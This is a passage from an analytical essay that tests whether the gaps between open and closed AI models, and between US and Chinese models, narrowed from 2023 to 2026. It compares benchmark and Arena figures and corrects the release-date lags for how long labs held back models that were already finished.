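|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |

On these figures, the gap almost closed in the summer of 2024, before DeepSeek's rise, and then partly reopened as OpenAI and Google released new closed models.

Changes in holding periods explain little of the fall in the gap. The best closed rating rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 5 points a month, so changing a holding period by one month moves the gap by about 5 points. Open labs might have shortened their holds by three months, which would have narrowed the gap by about 16 points. The gap fell by 167 points between May 2023 and August 2024. Even if closed models improved twice as fast then, quicker open releases would explain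 less than a fifth of the fall. Closed labs probably shortened their own holds in the same period, which would have widened the gap.

Open models did catch up in the votes, but votes measure which answers people like. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Stanford HAI found that closed models' lead fell from 15.9 points in late 2023 to 0.1 at the end of 2024. By then the best models were scoring close to the maximum, which left little room for a gap to show. On harder tests, Epoch AI found that o1 led the best open model before R1 by 20 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

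### A year in 2024, three months in 2025

Epoch AI's estimates of the gap in months seem to show an even sharper collapse. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at about three months.

The October figure is an average for January 2023 to October 2025, which includes November 2024, so the two figures are not two points on one trend. If the lag had been a year for most of that time and then dropped to three months, the average would have been much higher than three months.

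Epoch AI also changed its method, from comparing models on individual benchmarks in 2024 to comparing their ECI scores in 2025. Its researchers now counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Under that rule, the gap in July 2024 was zero, because Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite scoring 128 to Claude's 130. But in TIME's article, the same Llama model took about 16 months to match GPT-4.

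Both results can be right, because closed models hardly improved in between. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the ECI in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only four points more 15 months later. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI designed GPT-4's immediate successors to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. When the best released models improve that slowly, a two-point difference on the index can correspond to a gap of more than a year. The measured gap then depends far more on whether two models are counted as tied than on how long a lab held back either of them.

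The October average was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's later estimate of four months for early 2026 falls inside that range. The later estimate also averages over days, while the October one averages over capability levels. The two figures therefore give little reason to think the gap changed.

### From GPT-4 to o1

A fairer test is how long open labs took to match two closed models that were clearly ahead when they were released. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16.3 months after GPT-4, and R1 4.3 months after o1-preview, so the measured lag fell by 12 months.

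The true lag adds the leader's hold and subtracts the follower's. If OpenAI held GPT-4 for the full seven months, the true lag behind GPT-4 was 23.3 months minus Llama's hold. The true lag behind o1-preview was 4.3 months plus o1-preview's hold, minus R1's. For the true lag not to have fallen,

o1-preview's hold + Llama's hold − R1's hold ≥ 23.3 − 4.3 = 19 months

On the available evidence, changes in how long labs held back models cannot explain all of the apparent narrowing. OpenAI held o1-preview for at most ten months, counting from the first reports of the project behind it, and Meta held Llama for at most three. Even if DeepSeek released R1 the day it was ready, these delays would account for at most 13 months of the narrowing.

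Seven months is the maximum hold for GPT-4. If the version in Microsoft's Bing was already as capable as the final one, the hold might have been as short as five weeks, and the total needed drops from 19 months to 13. The holds could then just about explain the whole fall, but only if all four were at the extreme that favours this explanation. The ten months for o1-preview is especially doubtful, because it counts from an early stage of the project.

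With more likely values, the correction makes the convergence larger. Suppose OpenAI held back GPT-4 for five months and o1-preview for two and a half, Meta held back Llama for one month, and DeepSeek held back R1 for two weeks. The true lag would then have fallen from about 20 months to about six, a drop of 14 months rather than the 12 measured from release dates.

### Whether R1 matched o1

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that R1 was as good as o1-preview. The 4.3-month figure comes from the comparison across 17 benchmarks, and other tests gave different results.

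Cloutier and colleagues ran R1 and o1-preview on a set of benchmarks from the period and found that R1's combined score was 12 points lower. DeepSeek didn't close that gap until it released an improved R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code, open labs took even longer to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that neither version of R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models. By the summer of 2025, new models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had roughly matched DeepSeek's, but no open model had matched o1-preview 11 months after its release. Open labs had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same benchmark, so the lag may not have fallen at all.

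The choice of test changes how much the holds would have to explain.

| When an open model matched o1-preview | Measured lag | Total holds needed if OpenAI held GPT-4 for 7 months | Total needed if it held GPT-4 for 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, with R1 | 4.3 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| May 2025, with the improved R1 | 8.5 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Not within 11 months | Over 11 months | Under 12 months | Under 6 months |

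The likely values above give a total of about three months, so the true lag fell substantially if either version of R1 matched o1-preview. If neither did, these two cases don't show whether the lag fell. The conclusion therefore depends more on whether R1 matched o1-preview than on how long the labs held their models back.

### Conflicting trends since January 2025

Analysts also disagree about what happened after R1. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The comparison separates nine public benchmarks from eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly cannot see. The trend was similar on both sets, but in 2026 open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

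yaroslavvb's series, based on the Artificial Analysis index, has nearly the opposite shape. The lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 reached the level of Claude 3 Opus. It then shrank to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June.

Cloutier and colleagues also find convergence, using a different measure. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks such as programming), and use different benchmarks for each. They measure how long open labs took to match the first closed model of each era. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo about 17 months after OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Open labs took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

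Three cases are not many for a rule like that, and the last depends on a judgement about which model started the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts found it more reliable in use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released within three weeks of it. But GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open labs took six months to pass it.

They also consider the objection that long safety testing at closed labs makes the latest figure look too short. They reply that long waits are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before release, while Anthropic took about 114 days to release Fable 5 if it finished training Mythos in mid-February. They are right about the direction of the effect, since the measured lag would have grown if the leader had held its models back for less time. But neither GPT-4 nor Mythos is among the three models whose leads they timed.

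The measured lag fell from 8.5 months for o1-preview to 4.8 months for Opus 4.5. OpenAI held back o1-preview for at least nine days and Anthropic held back Opus 4.5 for at most three months, so the leader's hold grew by no more than 2.7 months. Open labs would also have had to shorten their own holds by at least a month for changes in holds to explain the whole fall. The true lag therefore probably fell too, though perhaps by less than 3.7 months.

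In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Nathan Lambert (2026) puts the gap at about six months and "holding steady", and thinks open models will most likely stay six to nine months behind. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Lambert notes that every four to six months, a new open model prompts talk that the gap is vanishing, and he doubts that a composite index can capture the abilities that matter most.

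### Could shorter holds explain the growth?

If the gap did grow after January 2025, shorter holds at closed labs are a possible cause. On the private benchmarks, the lag grew from roughly four months to between eight and ten, so closed labs would have had to shorten their holds by four to six months to account for the whole increase.

The 17-benchmark comparison measures each lag backward from the open model's release, so the relevant closed models are o1-preview at the start and models from about the middle of 2025, such as GPT-5, at the end. OpenAI held GPT-5 for at least four weeks. For shorter holds to explain all of the growth, OpenAI would need to have held o1-preview for at least five to seven months. The evidence doesn't rule that out, but two or three months is more likely, in which case shorter holds account for at most one or two months of the growth.

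More frequent launches may have added another month. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic one. Since the average wait for the next launch is half the interval, this change makes closed models cross each threshold about 35 days sooner.

Open labs could also have started holding models longer. DeepSeek may have held V4 for up to three months, compared with probably less than one for R1. But Z.ai was releasing models within hours in 2025, so a long wait for V4 would not show that open labs in general had slowed down.

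Changes in closed labs' release habits could explain two or three months of the growth in open models' lag on private tests, or about half of it. On public tests the lag grew by two months at most, and the same changes could explain all of it. The Arena gap grew by 42 points between August 2024 and March 2026. At 5 points a month, holds would have to shorten by about eight months to account for that rise, so shorter holds probably explain only a small part of it.

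### Same release dates, different lags

These analysts all use nearly the same release dates, so their disagreements must come mostly from something else. DeepSeek-V3, for example, appears in several of the data sets, and no one disputes its release date of 26 December 2024.

| Scale | Closed model at about the same level | Lag for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 9.8 months |
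| SemiAnalysis's early-era benchmarks | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7.4 months |
| ECI, October 2025 version | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.5 months |

The figures for the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI both measure the time since a closed model first scored at least as high, but they differ by more than six months because the two scales use different benchmarks. yaroslavvb warns that the Artificial Analysis index consists of today's hard benchmarks, on which older models score so low that their ranking is unreliable. That could have exaggerated the lag in late 2024, and therefore how much it shrank afterward.

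The trend also depends on how much weight each skill gets. Dborin broke the Artificial Analysis results down by benchmark and found that the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown moderately. A measure that gives coding more weight will therefore show more convergence. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding because they can train on so much public code and a computer can check whether a program works.

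The gap between open and closed models is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may work harder at raising their scores on public benchmarks. If so, private tests measure the gap more accurately, but they can also exaggerate it. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its closed models' scores.

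Epoch AI's rule for ties accounts for another two months, the difference between its estimates of four and six months for early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Kimi had caught up with Gemini only if a difference of about two points counts as a tie.

In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the latest gap probably looked too large because it had not yet scored several new open models. One of the models it named, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, later scored slightly below the improved R1, but Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3 scored almost four points above it, which confirmed that the gap had looked too large.

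The likely error from changes in how long labs hold back finished models is perhaps one or two months since January 2025, which is small compared with these differences of two to six months. Even if analysts knew exactly when each model was ready, they would have to agree on which tests to use before they could settle whether the gap had grown.

### Models that closed labs keep back

Epoch AI cautions that its estimates leave out strong models that closed labs hold back for safety or business reasons, so four months is probably too low. If closed labs hold back their models for about two months and open labs for two weeks, the true lag in early 2026 was five and a half months.

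These missing models distort the trend only if closed labs have started holding back more than before. Anthropic, at least, seems to have done so with Mythos, and a recent case shows how much this can affect the trend. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agentic benchmarks, although Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own work. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Open labs took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, so this looks like another collapse in the gap.

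But Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview, which was at roughly Fable's level, 15 weeks before the public got Fable. Moonshot held K3's weights for at least 11 days. Measured from when each model was ready, the true lag could have been as long as 20 weeks, or 4.7 months. The equivalent lag between Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 is about five to eight months, assuming Moonshot released K2.6 promptly.

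| | Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6 | Fable 5 to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured lag | 4.8 months | 1.6 months |
| Leader's hold | 0.4 to 3 months | Up to 3.5 months |
| Follower's hold | Assumed to be zero | At least 0.4 months |
| True lag | 5.2 to 7.8 months | Up to 4.7 months |

The measured lag between open and closed models fell by 3.2 months. If Anthropic held back Opus 4.5 for only 11 days and Mythos-level capability for the full 15 weeks, the true lag fell by half a month, and most of the measured fall came from the longer hold. More of the fall was real if the early Mythos was much weaker than Fable, or if Anthropic held back Opus 4.5 for longer than 11 days.

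Epoch AI's estimate of the gap for early 2026 does not yet reflect Anthropic's long delay in releasing Mythos, because no open model had matched Mythos by May. Analysts who see the gap shrinking in late 2026 should therefore check how long closed labs held back the models that open labs have just matched.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

Dborin half-jokingly forecast that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The date depends heavily on which models are used to draw the trend line. In yaroslavvb's data, a straight line from DeepSeek-V3 through DeepSeek V4 reaches zero in September 2026, but replacing V4 with GLM-5.2, released less than two months later, moves the date to March 2027.

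Whether the forecast came true also depends on the test. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, an open model had passed Fable 5 by August, much earlier than forecast. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results in which open models were still behind. In September, they were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs. In October, the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Neither result comes from the index Dborin used, but they make it unlikely that open models had caught up in every area by December.

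## Did the gap between US and Chinese models collapse?

The claim that China caught up with the United States depends on many of the same release dates as the claim about open models. In this comparison, though, Llama is on the American side, and the Chinese side includes closed models as well as open ones.

### Estimates from 2025

The best-known figures come from Arena. Stanford HAI reported that the top American model's rating was 9.26% higher than the top Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.70% higher in February 2025. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart made from the same data, shows leads of 103 and 23 points. Under the rating formula, the American model would be expected to win 64% of votes against the Chinese model at the first date and 53% at the second, excluding ties.

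Stanford HAI also compared the best scores on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | American lead, end of 2023 | American lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |

The American lead nearly disappeared on the three text-only tests, where the best models had little room left to improve. On MMMU, which includes images, the best model of 2024 scored 78% and American models kept 60% of their lead. Chinese labs may have been weaker at images, but we would also expect these results if scores close to the maximum on the easier tests hid part of the gap.

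The claim that the US lead fell from more than a year to less than three months comes from Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), which the firm marked as a preliminary draft. The firm's index combined seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The top-scoring models were OpenAI's o3 for the US and DeepSeek's improved R1 for China.

Epoch AI found a larger gap, with Chinese models trailing American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag stayed between four and 14 months throughout. Epoch measured it day by day, as it later did for open models, and treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

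In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were only three months behind closed ones on the same index, although many of the open models were the same Chinese ones. That estimate used a looser rule for ties, which probably explains much of the difference between three months and seven.

### The 80-point fall on Arena

How much of the Arena fall could have come from holding periods depends on how fast the American rating was rising. A lead of 103 points that equals 9.26% implies that the best Chinese rating in January 2024 was about 1,112 and the best American one about 1,215. By February 2025 the best American rating was 1,385. It had risen by 170 points in 13 months, or about 13 points a month, so

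score gap = 13 × (true lag + Chinese hold − American hold)

For the gap to fall by 80 points, the sum in brackets must fall by about six months. If the true lag stayed the same, American labs would have had to hold their models six months longer than before, or Chinese labs six months less, or the two changes together would have had to total six months.

Chinese labs could have shortened their holds by about three months at most, which would explain 39 points of the 80-point fall in the gap. To explain the rest, American labs would have had to hold models three months longer in early 2025 than in early 2024. The limited evidence on American holds in those years suggests that they got shorter instead. Each month cut from American holds would have added 13 points to the gap, so Chinese labs may have gained more ground than the ratings show.

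The rate of 13 points a month also favours a sceptic's case. Stanford HAI's 2026 report used Arena ratings with "style control", which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. In that series, the best American rating rose from 1,322 in May 2023 to 1,405 in February 2025, or about 4 points a month. At that rate, holding periods would have to change by 20 months to move the gap by 80 points.

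Correcting for style also changed the size of the gap. In February 2025, a Google model led DeepSeek's best by 23 points in the older series, while OpenAI's o1 led DeepSeek's R1 by only 5 points in the newer one. That 18-point difference is more than lengthening or shortening holding periods by a month would produce at either rate.

The earliest Arena figures are the least reliable. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, while China's top model had fewer than 1,000. That model was ChatGLM-6B, which had only six billion parameters. The gap probably reflects which Chinese models were on Arena, as well as how good China's best models were.

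### From over a year to under three months

Artificial Analysis's figures imply that the lag fell by more than nine months. Even if Chinese labs cut the time they hold back finished models by the full three months, American labs would have had to hold theirs back more than six months longer than before for changes in holding time alone to account for that drop.

Suppose the lag of over a year was the one behind GPT-4, which OpenAI held for at least five weeks. For longer holds to explain the fall in the lag, an American lab would have had to hold a model released in the spring of 2025 for more than seven months, and so have it ready by October 2024. OpenAI had released o1-preview only that September. There is no evidence that an American lab already had a model as good as those it released the following spring, so most of the fall on this index was probably real.

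The gap may not have narrowed for every ability. On Epoch AI's broader index, the improved R1 scored 142 and o3 scored 147, even though the improved R1 came out six weeks later. Seven tests made up mostly of short questions with checkable answers could easily favour R1 more than that index does.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by training date

Amodei made the clearest attempt to compare an American and a Chinese model by something other than release date. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, about six months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote in late January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, whereas DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December. He concluded that DeepSeek had produced a model close in performance to American models "7-10 months older", at a much lower cost.

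The two lags fit the formula from the worked cases if DeepSeek finished training V3 about a month before releasing it.

| | Sonnet finished in late April 2024 | Sonnet finished in late January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag by training date | 7 months | 10 months |
| V3's hold | 1 month | 1 month |
| Sonnet's hold | 2 months | 5 months |
| Lag by release date | 7 + 1 − 2 = 6 months | 10 + 1 − 5 = 6 months |

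The table uses Amodei's training dates, so this agreement is not independent support for his figure. It does show that the lag between the same two models can be described as either six months or seven to ten. If DeepSeek finished V3 just before its release, the lag by training date would be eight to eleven months.

Whether V3 had really matched Sonnet is less certain. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and the June version of Sonnet at 130. But Amodei said Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests, including Anthropic's internal ones, and much better at real-world programming. If he was right, DeepSeek needed longer than seven to ten months to catch up fully.

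Amodei had reasons to prefer a long lag. He runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, and he wrote his essay to argue for stronger American controls on chip exports to China. Some readers had taken DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed, and a larger American lead weakens that argument. Outsiders also can't check when Anthropic trained Sonnet. But he did call some of DeepSeek's engineering innovative, and he said that V3, rather than the more famous R1, should have caught people's attention.

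Even if every date is right, one pair of models is only enough to correct the size of the gap at one time. Correcting the trend requires a second pair from another year. The nearest candidate is Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6, where the true lag was about five to eight months. That looks shorter than the first pair's seven to ten months, but the ranges overlap, and different people judged whether the models in each pair were equal.

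### The two dates of o3

OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of date for an American model can matter. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Stanford HAI listed it among the notable releases of 2024, although in December OpenAI had opened it only to researchers for safety testing. Epoch AI's analysis treats it as an April 2025 release.

The date China caught up also depends on the scores. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, o3 scored 147.3, and the first Chinese model listed with a higher score is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 148.2. Eight weeks before Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 had come within one point of o3's score, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had come within 1.5 points in July 2025.

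| Chinese model | Condition for having caught up | Lag from announcement | Lag from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 25 July 2025 | Within 1.5 points | 7.1 months | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | Within 1 point | 11.4 months | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | Higher score | 13.2 months | 9.4 months |

In the table, using the announcement date adds nearly four months to each lag, and requiring a higher score instead of accepting a difference of 1.5 points adds six months. Two people using the same index could therefore honestly report lags of about three months and over a year.

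OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had announced. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI on visual puzzles, tried both. In December, the preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles with limited computing and 87.5% with 172 times as much, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 solved 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles.

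OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the preview. The released model could also process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and that the model customers got would use less computing power per question than the preview had.

On these puzzles, the preview OpenAI had in December was stronger than the model it sold in April, though the preview had extra help. The ECI covers many other skills, so the preview might not have scored 147 on it. If it would have, the true lag is closer to 13 months, and even that leaves out any time OpenAI had the preview before announcing it. If most of the ability on other tests came from work done between December and April, the true lag is closer to nine months. The time Moonshot held back its own model, probably a matter of weeks,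 should be subtracted from either figure.

An analyst who dates US models by their announcements should date Chinese models the same way. DeepSeek showed results from an R1 preview in November 2024, two months before releasing R1. Counting o3 from its announcement and R1 from its release would make the gap look larger only because the two models were dated differently.

### From GPT-4 to o3

The o3 figures can also be used to test a trend on a single scale. Epoch AI found that the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. By the same one-point rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched o3 after 7.5 months, so the measured lag fell by 6.5 months.

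Shorter holds by Chinese labs could explain up to three of those months. For holding periods to explain the rest, OpenAI would need to have held o3 for at least 3.5 months longer than GPT-4. If it held GPT-4 for only five weeks, it would need to have had a version of o3 as capable as the one it released by late November 2024, which is barely possible. If it held GPT-4 for a more likely five months, it would need to have had that version by the start of August 2024, before it had even released o1-preview.

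The true lag was therefore almost certainly shorter for o3 than for GPT-4. If OpenAI held GPT-4 for five months and o3 for four, and Chinese labs' holding times didn't change, the true lag fell by 7.5 months. This is strong evidence that China moved closer, but weaker evidence about the average gap, because Chinese labs took unusually long to match both models.

### "Effectively closed" at 39 points

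As of March 2026, Stanford HAI listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, at 1,464. This lead of 39 points, or 2.7%, is the basis for the statement that the gap had "effectively closed". With that lead, the American model should win about 56% of votes that don't end in a tie.

The gap had certainly shrunk since May 2023, but it had grown from 5 points to 39 since February 2025. Stanford HAI described the gap between open and closed models as having reopened when it stood at 49 points on the same scale, so two gaps with much the same recent history got opposite descriptions. The gaps differ by ten points only because Dola-Seed counts as Chinese but not as open-weight.

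The best American rating rose by 98 points between those two dates, or 7.5 points a month. A change in holds could explain the whole rise of 34 points only if American labs had shortened theirs by about four and a half months. Shortening them by one or two months is more plausible and would explain 8 to 15 points. The rest probably reflects American progress, or models better suited to what Arena's visitors like.

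The March result cannot be explained by American labs holding models back longer and so keeping Mythos Preview out of the comparison. Anthropic's employees had been using an early version for only a few weeks by then, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. Even a normal holding period would have kept Mythos off the chart.

### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, concluded that the gap was much larger. On 1 May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. It found V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

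CAISI's method resembles the ECI. Its chart uses 35 models and 16 benchmarks and gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model with a 200-point lead has three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated gap by six months, more than any plausible change in holding periods. V4 scored 90% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, almost the same as Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

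CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which limited its ability to choose unflattering ones, as a government competing with China might. It also ran V4 on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a badly configured copy of the model probably didn't cause the low scores.

CAISI found that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, so its data do not show a collapse, and correcting for holding periods would not change that. DeepSeek may have held V4 for up to three months, and OpenAI held GPT-5 for at least four weeks, so the lag between when the two models were finished was at least 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 months. If DeepSeek held V4 for one month and OpenAI held GPT-5 for two, the lag was nine months.

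### Did longer American holds create the convergence of 2026?

Claims of convergence returned in July 2026, when ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial company's research arm. The performance gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fallen to 9% in May and 6% in June. The analysts attributed much of the narrowing to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had topped a ranking for agentic coding.

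At least one American lab had just held back a model for longer than before. Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public got a model of that level. If this delay made Chinese models look closer to American ones, as a sceptic might argue, the effect should depend on when each estimate of the gap began to count Mythos.

| Estimate | Models that count | When a Mythos-level model first counts |
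|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Models open to the public on Arena | After the estimate |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Publicly released models | After the estimate |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Probably models ranked by the benchmark LiveBench | Probably 9 June or later |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Officially released models, including restricted ones | 7 April |

Holding back Mythos can make the score gap between US and Chinese models look smaller without changing the lag. CAISI measured V4's lag from the release of GPT-5, the American model V4 had matched, so American models far above V4 didn't affect the figure, whether they were public or not. A longer hold on Mythos could shrink the measured lag only once a Chinese model had reached Mythos's level.

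When a lab holds a model back for longer, the score gap shrinks immediately. If the measured lag was eight months and Mythos came out one and a half to three months later than it would have after a more usual hold, the lead in points would have been about a fifth to two-fifths smaller than otherwise, assuming no other American lab released a comparable model in the meantime. That could explain most of a fall from 10–15% to 9% in May.

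It doesn't explain the fall to 6% in June. If LiveBench ranked Claude Fable 5 in the month of its release, the gap should have widened, all else being equal. Unless Fable was missing from the ranking, GLM-5.2 and other Chinese releases probably caused the fall. A percentage gap in benchmark scores can also shrink because the leading model is close to the maximum score.

In July, Kimi K3 overtook Fable on SemiAnalysis's agentic tests, which is the better example of a convergence created by holding periods. The right date for K3 when comparing countries is 16 July, the day Moonshot first offered it as a service.

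| American date for the Mythos level | Lag to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| 9 June, public release of Fable 5 | 1.2 months |
| 7 April, restricted release of Mythos Preview | 3.3 months |
| 24 February, first use by Anthropic's employees | 4.7 months |

Judged by public release dates, China was only five weeks behind, but the true lag could have been nearly five months, as in the comparison of open and closed models. That is still shorter than the eight months CAISI reported, but the two figures come from different tests. US labs holding back finished models for longer can explain why the gap looked so small in July, but it doesn't tell us whether the actual gap had shrunk since the spring.

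These comparisons leave out some American systems. Epoch AI's May table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

The autumn reports disagreed as much as the earlier ones. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) ran in September under a headline that said China was closing the technology gap. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, which it called the lowest on record, and credited a widening group of developers beyond DeepSeek. But 3% would not be a record low in the Arena series in Stanford HAI's report, where the gap was 0.4% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026.

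In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed pointed to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). October's hacking tests showed a somewhat smaller gap in that area, with GLM-5.3 matching closed models from six to seven months earlier.

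Near the top of a test's scale, a model can trail by only 3% and still be many months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition and level with it on another, though its overall lag was eight months.

If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, release dates alone won't show why. Fewer chips or less distillation would increase the true lag. China's draft rule requiring government approval to share frontier models abroad could make Chinese labs hold back finished models for longer, which would increase only the measured lag.
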